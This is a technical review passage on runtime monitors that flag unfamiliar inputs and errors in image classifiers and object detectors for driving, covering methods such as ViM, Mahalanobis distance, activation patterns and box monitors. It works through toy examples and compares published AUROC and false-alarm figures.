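Virtual-logit matching (ViM) uses both features and logits. The last layer usually turns many features into far fewer logits, so the features can change in some directions without changing any logit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, first find the main directions in which the training features extend. For each frame, the monitor measures the length *r* of whatever part of the feature vector lies outside those directions. It treats *αr* as the logit of an extra "unknown" class and computes that class's softmax probability:

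ViM = exp(*αr*) / (exp(*αr*) + Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*l<sub>k</sub>*))

The constant *α* is the average largest logit on training images divided by the average *r*, which puts the new logit on the same scale as the others. ViM ranks frames in the same order as *αr* + *E*, which is the energy score plus a measure of what the logits leave out. With one large network, its AUROC averaged 90.9% over four OOD collections, compared with 86.6% for the best alternative. ViM is still a standard baseline in 2026.

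### An example by hand

Suppose a toy network classifies image crops as pedestrians, cyclists or cars using two features, *z*₁ and *z*₂. Its logits are *z*₁ for pedestrian, *z*₂ for cyclist and 9 − (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2 for car. In training, the average features were (8, 2) for pedestrians, (2, 8) for cyclists and (2, 2) for cars. Within each class, both features had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they tended to rise and fall together. For a crop whose features differ from a class mean by (*a*, *b*), the squared Mahalanobis distance is then

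(*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36

Suppose the monitors raise an alarm when the largest probability is below 0.70, the negative energy is below 6.0, or the squared distance is above 6.0. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and the classes are equally common, each threshold accepts about 95% of familiar crops.

| Crop | Features | Logits (pedestrian, cyclist, car) | Largest probability | Negative energy | Squared distance |
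|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | 6, 0, 6 | 0.50 (alarm) | 6.69 | 4.4 |
| B | (9, 1) | 9, 1, 4 | 0.99 | 9.01 | 10.0 (alarm) |
| C | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 | 0.79 | 5.74 (alarm) | 2.5 |

Each crop sets off a different monitor. For crop A, the network assigns similar probabilities to pedestrian and car, so the largest probability is low enough to raise an alarm. The energy monitor does not raise one because both logits are fairly high. The Mahalanobis distance is also small because the two features, both 2 below the pedestrian average, usually fall together.

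Crop B is only half as far from the pedestrian average in a straight line, but one feature is above the average and the other below it, which was rare among training pedestrians. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, the squared distance is (1 + 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 10. The network is very confident about this crop, so neither output score triggers an alarm.

For crop C, the car logit is well above the other two, but all three are low. None of the formulas use the correct label, so the table does not show which of the three alarms, if any, caught a mistake.

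### Setting the threshold

Developers often set the threshold using familiar images alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) does this by choosing an acceptable alarm rate, such as 5%, then computing the nearest-neighbour score for every reference image and sorting the results. With 10,000 images and a 5% alarm rate, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest distance. Kim and Yoon (2026) describe the same 95% convention as typical.

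This procedure needs no examples of failure, but it controls only how often the monitor raises an alarm on familiar images, not what share of the network's failures the monitor catches. Some alarms on familiar images will be correct, because networks make mistakes on those too.

In the toy example, the share of familiar crops with a squared distance above *t* is exp(−*t*/2), or about 5% for *t* = 6. Lowering *t* to 4 would make the Mahalanobis monitor reject crop A as well, but it would also reject 13.5% of familiar crops. For a camera that takes ten frames per second, a 5% alarm rate means one alarm every two seconds on average. A car could not brake for every alarm, so its designer would have to either raise the threshold and miss more errors, or wait for several alarms in a row, which leaves less time to brake.

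Developers can tune a monitor for the specific conditions that worry them. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that can, for example, maximise the detection of blurry images while still accepting at least 70% of familiar ones. The paper also shows how much the best monitor depends on the condition. On a digit classifier, energy had an AUROC of 82% for Japanese characters but only 21% for digits with inverted colours, which it usually rated as more familiar than ordinary digits. The Mahalanobis distance scored at least 97% on both. In the same comparison, the values for energy and maximum logit add up to 100 for every kind of image. The two scores should behave almost identically, so one of them probably has its sign reversed.

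### Recorded patterns and boxes

Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of software and hardware, developed monitors that record which of the network's internal states occurred in training and raise an alarm on any others.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that treats each neuron, a unit that computes one number, as either on or off. Many networks replace negative values with zero, and a neuron counts as on if its value is above zero. For each class, the monitor stores the on/off patterns of all training images the network classified correctly. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern is not among those stored for that class.

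Exact matching would cause too many alarms, so the monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in up to *γ* positions. Storing the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure, keeps the search fast but handles only about 200 neurons in practice. For larger layers, developers monitor only the neurons that most influence the class in question.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign and misclassifies 3.27% of validation images. They built the monitor only for the stop sign and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer.

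| Positions allowed to differ (*γ*) | Images that caused an alarm | Alarms on misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

At *γ* = 3, more than half of the alarms were on real mistakes, which is impressive for such an accurate network. However, the sample seems to have been tiny. All eight percentages fit a set of 240 images, with 79 alarms at *γ* = 0, 8 of them on mistakes, and 11 alarms at *γ* = 3, 6 of them on mistakes. If those counts are right, the looser matching removed 66 false alarms but missed two more mistakes. The paper does not give the total number of mistakes on these images, so coverage is unknown.

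Coverage can be calculated for their digit classifier, which had an error rate of 1.19%. Raising *γ* from 0 to 2 made alarms more reliable, increasing the share that flagged real mistakes from 11% to 32%. But the share of all images that caused an alarm fell from 7.66% to 0.6%, and coverage dropped from about 69% to 16%, so the monitor missed most of the errors.

Box monitors keep the actual feature values. The simplest version records the smallest and largest value of each feature in training, *m<sub>i</sub>* and *M<sub>i</sub>*, adds a small margin *δ*, and raises an alarm if any feature leaves its range:

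*z<sub>i</sub>* < *m<sub>i</sub>* − *δ*  or  *z<sub>i</sub>* > *M<sub>i</sub>* + *δ*

A single box doesn't capture how features vary together. If the toy network's pedestrians had ranged from 5.5 to 10.5 on the first feature and from −0.5 to 4.5 on the second, a box monitor would have accepted crop B. *Outside the Box* (2019) therefore sorts each class's training images into clusters and draws a smaller box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an image if its features fall inside any box for its predicted class.

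Boxes can also help with formal proofs. Proving that a whole network never gives a dangerous output is usually too hard, but it may be possible to prove this for the last few layers if the features entering them stay inside the box. The monitor then checks that condition on every frame. The proof does not cover the earlier layers, which may have turned a dangerous scene into features that fall inside the box.

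The original box monitors only accept or reject. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) counts how many features leave their ranges, which gives a score with an adjustable threshold. The method also monitors several layers at once. On a CIFAR-10 network, adding earlier layers raised the AUROC from 92.5% to 95.5% for images very different from the training data. For images that resembled the training data, it made little difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered the AUROC from 79.6% to 76.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

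### Heads that learn to predict errors

The methods so far do not need examples of the network's mistakes. A learned head does. Developers freeze the primary network, run it on labelled images and record its internal features *h* for each one, along with *e*, which is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. They then train a small extra network to estimate the probability of an error, *q*(*h*), by minimising the average of

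−[*e* log *q*(*h*) + (1 − *e*) log(1 − *q*(*h*))]

This penalty is large when the head gives a low probability to an error that happened, or a high probability to one that did not. On the road, the head takes the features the primary network has just computed and raises an alarm if *q*(*h*) is above a threshold. A loss-prediction head works the same way but estimates the size of the error.

It can be hard to find enough mistakes to train the head on. The traffic-sign network was right on 99.98% of its training images but only 96.73% of its validation images. At those rates, it would make about two mistakes on ten thousand training images and about 327 on ten thousand new ones. Developers therefore need to keep some labelled images out of the primary network's training and save them for the head. They also have to collect the mistakes again whenever they retrain the primary network.

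Other heads learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one in 2016 on the classifier's features, its softmax output and the error of an added component that reconstructed the image. The training required examples of unfamiliar images. SAFE, a more recent method for object detectors, trains a small network on features from the backbone layers that react most strongly to unfamiliar inputs.

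### From whole images to single objects

An object detector predicts many boxes per image, so a monitor usually scores each box separately. The output scores apply directly, because every box has its own class logits. The distance methods need features that describe the object in the box, so the monitor averages the backbone's feature map over the area the box covers.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compares the main methods on two publicly released detectors of the same design. One was trained on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and the other on BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. The unfamiliar objects came from a third set, MS-COCO. PLUM is the paper's own method.

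| Score | AUROC, everyday photographs | AUROC, driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 83.2% | 75.9% |
| Energy | 83.6% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7% | 90.1% |
| ViM | 74.6% | 90.4% |
| SAFE (learned) | 78.6% | 92.0% |
| PLUM | 91.5% | 95.1% |

The Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance on everyday photographs, but PLUM is also a Mahalanobis distance, with two changes. One is to read the last stage of the backbone instead of the later layers, which keep less of what distinguishes an unknown object. The other is to compare each box only with familiar boxes of similar size that also touch, or also do not touch, the edge of the image. If *n* such boxes have scores *r*₁, …, *r<sub>n</sub>*, with low scores meaning unfamiliar, a new box with score *S* gets the rank

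*u* = (1 + number of *r<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *S*) / (*n* + 1)

and the monitor raises an alarm when *u* is below, say, 0.05. In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. The giraffe's rank was 0.002, while a real horse had a rank of 0.92. A zebra that looked like a horse got through.

The second change matters because small boxes and boxes cut off by the image's edge have unusual features even when the object is familiar. With a single threshold meant to reject 5% of familiar boxes in the driving scenes, the monitor rejected almost none in some groups and 37% in others. Separate comparisons narrowed the range to between 2.6% and 5.8%. A distant pedestrian makes a small box, so an average alarm rate can hide poor results for the objects a car needs to notice early.

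If a frame has 20 familiar boxes and each independently has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Boxes in the same image are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but designers still need a rule for turning box alarms into a decision about the frame.

The comparison also measures only part of what a safety monitor has to do. It counts every box on an ordinary image as familiar, even if the detector was wrong, and it ignores missed objects because they have no box to score. One alternative is to train a head to predict how well the detector did on the whole frame. Dario and colleagues cite one such method, by Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, which predicts mean average precision, a standard measure that falls when a detector misses objects or draws wrong boxes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) directly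 addresses how to detect missed safety-critical objects.

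## What can shared features hide from a monitor?

A shared-feature monitor can respond only to differences that survive in the features. Write *φ*(*x*) for the features that the backbone computes from image *x*, and *g* for whatever calculation the monitor performs on them. If two images *x* and *x*′ have the same features, then

*g*(*φ*(*x*)) = *g*(*φ*(*x*′))

and the monitor gives both images the same verdict. This is true of every *g*, whether it is a softmax score, an energy, a distance, a box or a learned head. The network's output head also works from *φ*, so the network gives both images the same answer. If the two images need different answers, the network is wrong on at least one of them, and the monitor cannot single it out. When the network is right on the other, an alarm on both is half false, and silence on both is a joint failure.

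The features of two real frames rarely match exactly, but a similar problem arises when frames the network gets right and frames it gets wrong have nearly the same features. Among frames whose features are close to some value *z*, let *η*(*z*) be the share on which the network is wrong. A monitor that reads only *z* can do no better than raise its alarms where *η*(*z*) is highest. If *η*(*z*) is 3%, raising alarms on those frames produces 97 false alarms for every three errors caught, whatever formula the monitor uses.

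The argument applies to whichever layer the monitor reads. Each layer works from the output of the layers before it, so later layers can lose information about the image but cannot regain it. A difference that is missing from the last layer may still be present in an earlier one.

### Lost evidence and unused evidence

Suppose a toy network labels dark patches on a road as shadows or cars, based on each patch's darkness, width and texture. In training, shadows averaged 8, 3 and 1 on these measurements and cars averaged 3, 8 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. Texture did not distinguish shadows from cars, so the backbone passes on only darkness and width. The head uses darkness as the logit for "shadow" and width as the logit for "car".

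Now a lorry tyre is lying in the lane, with a darkness of 8, a width of 3 and a texture of 9. The backbone turns it into (8, 3), the same features as an average shadow. The softmax probability of "shadow" is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁵), or 0.993, and the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is zero. The network classifies the tyre as a shadow, and any shared-feature monitor that accepts an average shadow also accepts the tyre.

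If the backbone instead keeps texture as a third feature but the head gives it no weight, the logits are still 8 and 3. The network makes the same mistake with the same confidence, and the softmax, maximum-logit and energy monitors still miss it. But the tyre's texture is 8 standard deviations from the average, which gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 64. If the features are independent and Gaussian, 95% of ordinary shadows score below about 7.8, so a distance monitor using only the network's own features would easily catch the error.

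The network's output is the same whether the backbone lost the evidence or the head failed to use it, so nobody can tell from the output alone which happened. How much a shared-feature monitor can achieve depends on how often each failure occurs in real networks.

### Feature collapse and distance-preserving training

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses "feature collapse" to describe a backbone that gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. Its example is a network trained to separate two clusters of points on a plane. Only one direction matters for telling the clusters apart, and the trained network squeezes the whole plane onto a line, so a point far from both clusters ends up on top of one of them.

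Their remedy is to train the network so that it roughly preserves distances. The condition, called bi-Lipschitz, is that for any two images

*a* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *b* · *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *d* is the distance between the images and *a* and *b* are positive constants. The lower bound means that different images always have different features, which would remove the premise of the same-features argument. The upper bound stops a little noise from causing a large jump in the features. Developers usually approximate the condition with two devices: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input.

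In early experiments, Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two monitors that place a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, on top of the features. The monitors had to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. With the constraint, AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 for one monitor and from 0.876 to 0.958 for the other. But the unconstrained networks used an older design, VGG-19, while the constrained ones were Wide ResNets, so the constraint may account for only part of the improvement.

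*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results with a simpler monitor, which fits one Gaussian per class to the features of a constrained network. Its AUROC on house numbers was 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for a softmax-based score on an ordinary network, and classification accuracy was practically unchanged. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training data, the gap was smaller, at 91.3% against 89.4%. This comparison also changes both the training and the score.

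Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with the full condition. The constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. They improved detection on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on microscope images of tissue. They also made the network less accurate on altered versions of familiar images. For example, a digit classifier that has to preserve colour does worse when the colours change. This is a serious drawback for a safety monitor, because catching a larger share of the errors may not make up for a network that is wrong more often.

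The condition also cannot hold exactly in most networks. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the Wide ResNet turns it into 640 features. A continuous function that maps an entire space into one with fewer dimensions must send some different points to the same place. Reversible networks avoid this by never reducing the number of values, but they need much more memory and can be hard to train.

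Even a perfect guarantee would be based on distances between raw images, which Van Amersfoort and colleagues themselves note mean little. A distant pedestrian changes only a few dozen pixels, so the lower bound guarantees only a small change in the features, while a passing cloud can change every pixel.

### The familiarity hypothesis

In feature collapse, the network represents an unfamiliar object with familiar features. An unfamiliar object can also produce few features of any kind, because the network never learned any that describe it. The familiarity hypothesis is that standard detectors of novel objects respond mainly to the absence of familiar features rather than to the presence of new ones.

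According to the hypothesis, the maximum-logit score detects novel objects because they contain fewer of the patterns that the network's features respond to. All the logits therefore tend to be low, and a low maximum triggers the alarm. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes had an average of about ten features with a value above 1, compared with about six for images from the other four classes.

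The features that go missing might describe the background rather than the object, so the proponents of the hypothesis ran an experiment to check. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held back seven others, including cars and cats. They then blurred the object, but not its surroundings, in each photograph of a familiar kind of object. Any feature that changed must depend at least partly on the object.

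After sorting the features this way, they used 857 photographs of unfamiliar objects to measure how much each type of feature lowered the logit from its average for the predicted class. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, the logit was about 7.5 below average, and features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of that. Across all the photographs, these features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

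If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should cause a false alarm. The researchers tested this by blurring the object in familiar photographs and comparing these with the unfamiliar ones. AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, close to guessing. However, their blur was much more severe than most real occlusion, and they counted every alarm on a familiar object as false. On a road, some of those alarms would be correct, because a network is more likely to misjudge a pedestrian who is half hidden behind a van.

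A more worrying prediction is that the monitor will miss a novel object that appears beside a familiar one, because the familiar object produces all the usual features and keeps the maximum logit high. The blurring experiment could not test this because it left out photographs with several objects. Scoring each object separately, as monitors for object detectors do, works only if the detector draws a box around the novel object. An object with few familiar features probably resembles empty background in the feature space, and detectors do not draw boxes around background.

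The hypothesis also predicts that training on more kinds of object should help, even if the system never needs to name them. In one test, a network learned ten classes from CIFAR-100 and the monitor had to detect ten others. Adding the remaining 80 classes to training raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Charpentier and colleagues found that starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, raised one monitor's average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90.

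A further prediction, that the maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, has held up less well. The reasoning is that the maximum logit uses only the features that matter for each class, while the Mahalanobis distance uses all of them. The maximum logit did win, by 0.883 to 0.597, when the novel objects came from held-out CIFAR-10 classes. But in the comparison of object detectors described earlier, the Mahalanobis distance beat softmax and energy by more than ten points on driving scenes. In at least some networks, then, unfamiliar objects evidently affect the features in ways beyond the absence of familiar patterns.

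A novel object can also have too many familiar features. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) describes a "familiarity trap" in which new categories that closely resemble known ones tend to be mistaken for them with high confidence.

### Strange features, uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such failures are inevitable. A feature-based monitor measures whether an image's features are far from those seen in training, and a logit-based monitor measures whether the network is uncertain which of its known labels to assign. Neither measures whether the image came from a different distribution, and a network trained only to separate its own classes need not learn features that distinguish such images.

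Their simplest demonstration resembles the tyre example. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it images of dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, because the network had not been trained to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

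To measure this effect in larger networks, Li and colleagues split a monitor's error into parts. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and, for each collection of unfamiliar images, trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. A real monitor has no such examples. They call the oracle's error, measured as 1 minus its AUROC, irreducible.

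They then gave the Mahalanobis monitor a smaller advantage by letting it use only the directions in feature space that best separated the two groups. This raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. In the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle. Much of the evidence was therefore in the features, but the monitor mixed it with irrelevant variation. Developers cannot easily exploit this, because the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

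Irreducible error falls slowly as networks get larger. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on a vast collection of internet images, still had an irreducible error of over 5% on a difficult set of unfamiliar classes. All the practical monitors had considerably higher error.

"Irreducible" is too strong for this result. The oracle draws a flat boundary through the last layer's features, and a curved boundary or an earlier layer might separate images that it could not. The experiment estimates what linear methods can extract from one layer. The same-features argument proves that a limit exists, but not that it is 5%.

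Logit-based monitors also make mistakes because a network can be unsure how to label a familiar image and confident about an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and networks are unsure which one to name. Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based scores distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar ones and found an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 networks, logit-based monitors wrongly accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

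This part of the criticism matters less for a safety monitor, which is meant to detect wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs. If a network's label for a cluttered but familiar scene is uncertain, the designer may want an alarm. The dogs are a problem for either purpose, because the network mislabels them and the monitor has almost no information with which to detect the error.

Li and colleagues also tried common remedies. Combining a feature score with a logit score helped on some networks and datasets, but not consistently. Any overlap in the features affects both scores. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about a chosen set of unfamiliar images, usually improved detection of new classes but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

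A network can also have an extra class for "anything else". In one test, a network had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to collect representative examples in advance for driving, where unusual objects are likely to differ from one another.

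### Does neural collapse help or harm?

Classifiers trained for a long time tend towards a very regular arrangement of features, known as neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

- All the images of a class have nearly the same features, so the variation within each class shrinks towards zero.
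- The class averages are equally far apart and as widely separated as possible. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle.
- The weights that the last layer uses for each class point in the same direction as that class's average.
- Classifying an image amounts to picking the nearest class average.

Neural collapse, which describes the features of familiar images, need not lead to feature collapse, which concerns where unfamiliar images land. If each class shrinks to a point, most of the feature space is empty, and an unfamiliar image that lands in the empty part is easy to detect. But *K* class averages span at most *K* − 1 directions. If the network suppresses every other direction for all images, an unfamiliar image that differs from familiar ones only in the suppressed directions will land on one of the points.

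Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that the harmful outcome is typical of networks trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. They give a simple linear model of why. Let an image be *x* = *y***a** + **s**, where the label *y* is +1 or −1, **a** is the direction in which the two classes differ, and **s** is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes features *Ax*, predicts the label from **w**ᵀ*Ax*, and minimises

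E[log(1 + exp(−*y* **w**ᵀ*Ax*))] + (*λ*/2)(‖**w**‖² + ‖*A*‖²)

The second term penalises large weights. Any part of *A* that responds to directions perpendicular to **a** adds to this penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best *A* has no such part. If a new image differs from a familiar one by some **δ** perpendicular to **a**, then *A***δ** = 0 and the two images have identical features.

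Deep networks are not linear, so Yang and colleagues also measured the effective number of directions along which their features vary. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the variance along the *i*-th main direction, the effective rank is exp(−Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*). It equals *n* when the variance is spread evenly over *n* directions. A network trained to sort satellite images into seven classes had 2,048 features but an effective rank of about 8. In six of the eight collections, the effective rank was within about 15% of the number of classes. The exceptions were the collections of rock and rubbish photographs, where images of the same class vary a great deal.

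Their remedy uses a small version of DINOv2 as a teacher. While the network trains, an extra head learns to predict the parts of the teacher's features that do not separate the classes. This forces the backbone to keep information it would otherwise drop. Developers discard the head and the teacher after training, so the remedy adds no computation on the road. The table gives average false-alarm rates when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images.

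| Monitor | Images of a different kind | New classes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, ordinary training | 52.7% | 73.9% |
| Mahalanobis, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| Mahalanobis, training with the teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Mahalanobis on the teacher's own features | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Monitors given ordinary training were surprisingly poor at an easy task, such as detecting that a photograph of a house number is not a tissue slide. The teacher's features made that task almost trivial, so the images were not the obstacle. Every monitor, including the one that used the teacher, failed on new classes of the same kind. Footage from a camera that films only runways on approach might be similar to the satellite images, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

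Harun and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In each layer of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, they measured how far the features had collapsed and how well they could be used to detect unfamiliar images. More collapsed layers were better for detection (correlation 0.77) but worse as a basis for learning new classes (correlation −0.60). They therefore recommend encouraging collapse near the output and preventing it in the backbone. Both groups cite the same earlier study, by Haas and colleagues, as support.

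A correlation across layers is not very strong evidence, since later layers differ from earlier ones in many ways besides collapse. Experiments that deliberately tighten the clusters are more informative, but they also disagree with each other. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a penalty that pulls each image's features towards the average for its class. On CIFAR-10, this slightly lowered the average AUROC, from 0.948 to 0.937.

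Supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away, had much larger effects, both helpful and harmful. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it often makes collapse more severe. Yet on CIFAR-10 it cut the share of unfamiliar images that a nearest-neighbour monitor wrongly accepted from 30.3% to 10.9%. In the single-domain networks of Yang and colleagues, it made the nearest-neighbour monitor worse at detecting images of a different kind, raising its false-alarm rate from 35.0% to 44.4%.

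The variety of the training data may explain the difference. A network that separates frogs from lorries needs features for many kinds of pattern, and an unfamiliar image will probably disturb some of them. Tight clusters then make the disturbance easier to detect. A network that only separates types of tissue may have no feature that an image of a house number would disturb. This explanation fits the results so far, but none of these papers varies only the diversity of the data.

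### Faint signals and earlier layers

Collapse often shrinks the evidence that an image is unfamiliar without erasing it. Yang and colleagues found that in 28 of 30 tests on the six most collapsed collections, unfamiliar images had larger feature values outside the main directions than familiar images did. The difference is small, so a monitor may not detect it.

If the backbone shrinks texture to one-twentieth of its size in the tyre example, shadows average 0.05 on this feature, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the tyre has 0.45. The straight-line distance from the tyre to the average shadow is only 0.4, and the tyre is closer to that average than about 92% of real shadows are. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the standard deviation, so the tyre is still 8 standard deviations out and its squared distance is still 64. But developers often add a small constant to every variance to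 keep the calculation stable. If they add 0.1, the squared distance falls to 0.16/0.1025, or about 1.6, and the monitor no longer raises an alarm.

Peng and colleagues built a monitor to recover such signals. It splits each feature vector into a part along the main directions of the training features and a residual part, then measures the nearest-neighbour distance for each. It rescales both distances by how much they vary among familiar images and averages them. Even a tiny residual can therefore count for half the score. In one network trained on CIFAR-100, the main directions held 490 times as much variance as the rest.

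They were particularly interested in images that should be easy to reject, such as handwritten digits given to a network trained on colour photographs. The table shows the share of digits that each monitor wrongly accepted for three networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM | Nearest neighbours | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.01% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 2.3% |
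| DenseNet-101 | 62.9% | 98.6% | 41.5% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 19.1% | 100.0% | 96.9% | 83.5% | 54.9% |

A monitor that accepts every handwritten digit as a normal colour photograph could plausibly accept the output of a broken camera. But at least one monitor could usually detect the digits. The energy score already caught almost every digit on the Wide ResNet, and the plain nearest-neighbour monitor did so on DenseNet-101, where the new method made detection slightly worse.

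The table is also evidence against the proposed explanation. If the main directions merely mask the residual, the Mahalanobis distance should have done well, because it amplifies weak directions. Instead, it did worst on all three networks. ViM, which measures a residual directly, was nearly as bad on two of them.

Results on other images were mixed. With a network trained on ImageNet, the method improved on nearest neighbours for five of seven collections, but it raised the rate of wrong acceptances from 64.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be difficult. For simulated sensor noise, Peng and colleagues highlight a rise in AUROC from 79.7% with the softmax score to 94.9% with their method, but plain nearest neighbours already reached 93.4%.

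A monitor can also recover lost evidence by reading earlier layers. Ray's monitor, which combines features from an early and a late stage of the network, had an average AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.897 for a nearest-neighbour monitor. However, Ray trained the monitor's final step on 5,000 pictures of house numbers and then used other house numbers as one of the three test sets, an advantage the nearest-neighbour monitor did not have. The box monitor of Yahiaoui and colleagues is a fairer test of earlier layers because it needs no unfamiliar images for training. Earlier layers helped that monitor only with images very different from the training data.

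This pattern makes sense because an early layer would almost certainly preserve the texture of every leaf, kerb and puddle along with that of the tyre, and the monitor has no examples of tyres to show which textures matter. Early features also describe the image more than how the network processes it. A monitor that uses only the first layer works from something close to the raw pixels, which saves some computation but provides little information about where this particular network makes errors.

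## Do shared-feature monitors miss the network's own errors?

The same-features argument shows that a shared-feature monitor must miss some errors, but not how common those errors are. To find out, developers run the primary network on labelled images, mark each output right or wrong, and then run the monitor with a threshold they fixed beforehand. The monitor's coverage, the share of errors it catches, means little without its false-alarm rate.

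Most published figures measure how well a monitor tells one collection of images from another, and the primary network's answers don't affect the score. When Guérin and colleagues reviewed earlier monitors, they listed eleven papers that tested detection of unfamiliar or altered images, four that tested detection of the network's errors, and two that tested both. The list is only a sample, but it is consistent with the later survey by Schotschneider and colleagues, in which three of 16 systems targeted ordinary errors.

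### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues first worked out how much safety a flawless OOD detector would provide, one that rejected every OOD image and accepted every familiar one. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers, and paired each dataset with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios.

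The network is wrong on every out-of-distribution image that shows a new kind of object. Even in tests with these images, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, because some of its alarms were for images that the network had classified correctly.

The CIFAR-10 network described at the start shows how this happens. It misclassifies about 630 of the 10,000 ordinary test images, and about 4,480 of the same images at three times the brightness. A perfect OOD detector would reject all the bright images. It would catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but would also reject 5,520 images that the network had classified correctly.

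These percentages depend heavily on how many OOD images the experimenter adds. Suppose 1% of a camera's frames show a new kind of object, and the network gets 6.3% of the others wrong. In 10,000 frames, it makes 100 errors on new objects and about 624 on familiar ones. The perfect OOD detector then catches only 100 of about 724 errors, or 14%.

### Rankings change with the target

The same study then compared six real monitors: softmax, energy, the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor from *Outside the Box*, and versions of softmax and energy that use ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before the last layer computes its logits. For each pair of monitors, it tested statistically whether one consistently beat the other across the 54 scenarios. The researchers ran the comparison twice, first with OOD images as the detection target and then with the network's errors.

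The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it had no such lead in catching OOD images. ReAct's advantage over plain softmax and energy was also easier to see for errors than for OOD images. A developer who chose a monitor from the OOD results could therefore pass over the one that catches the most errors.

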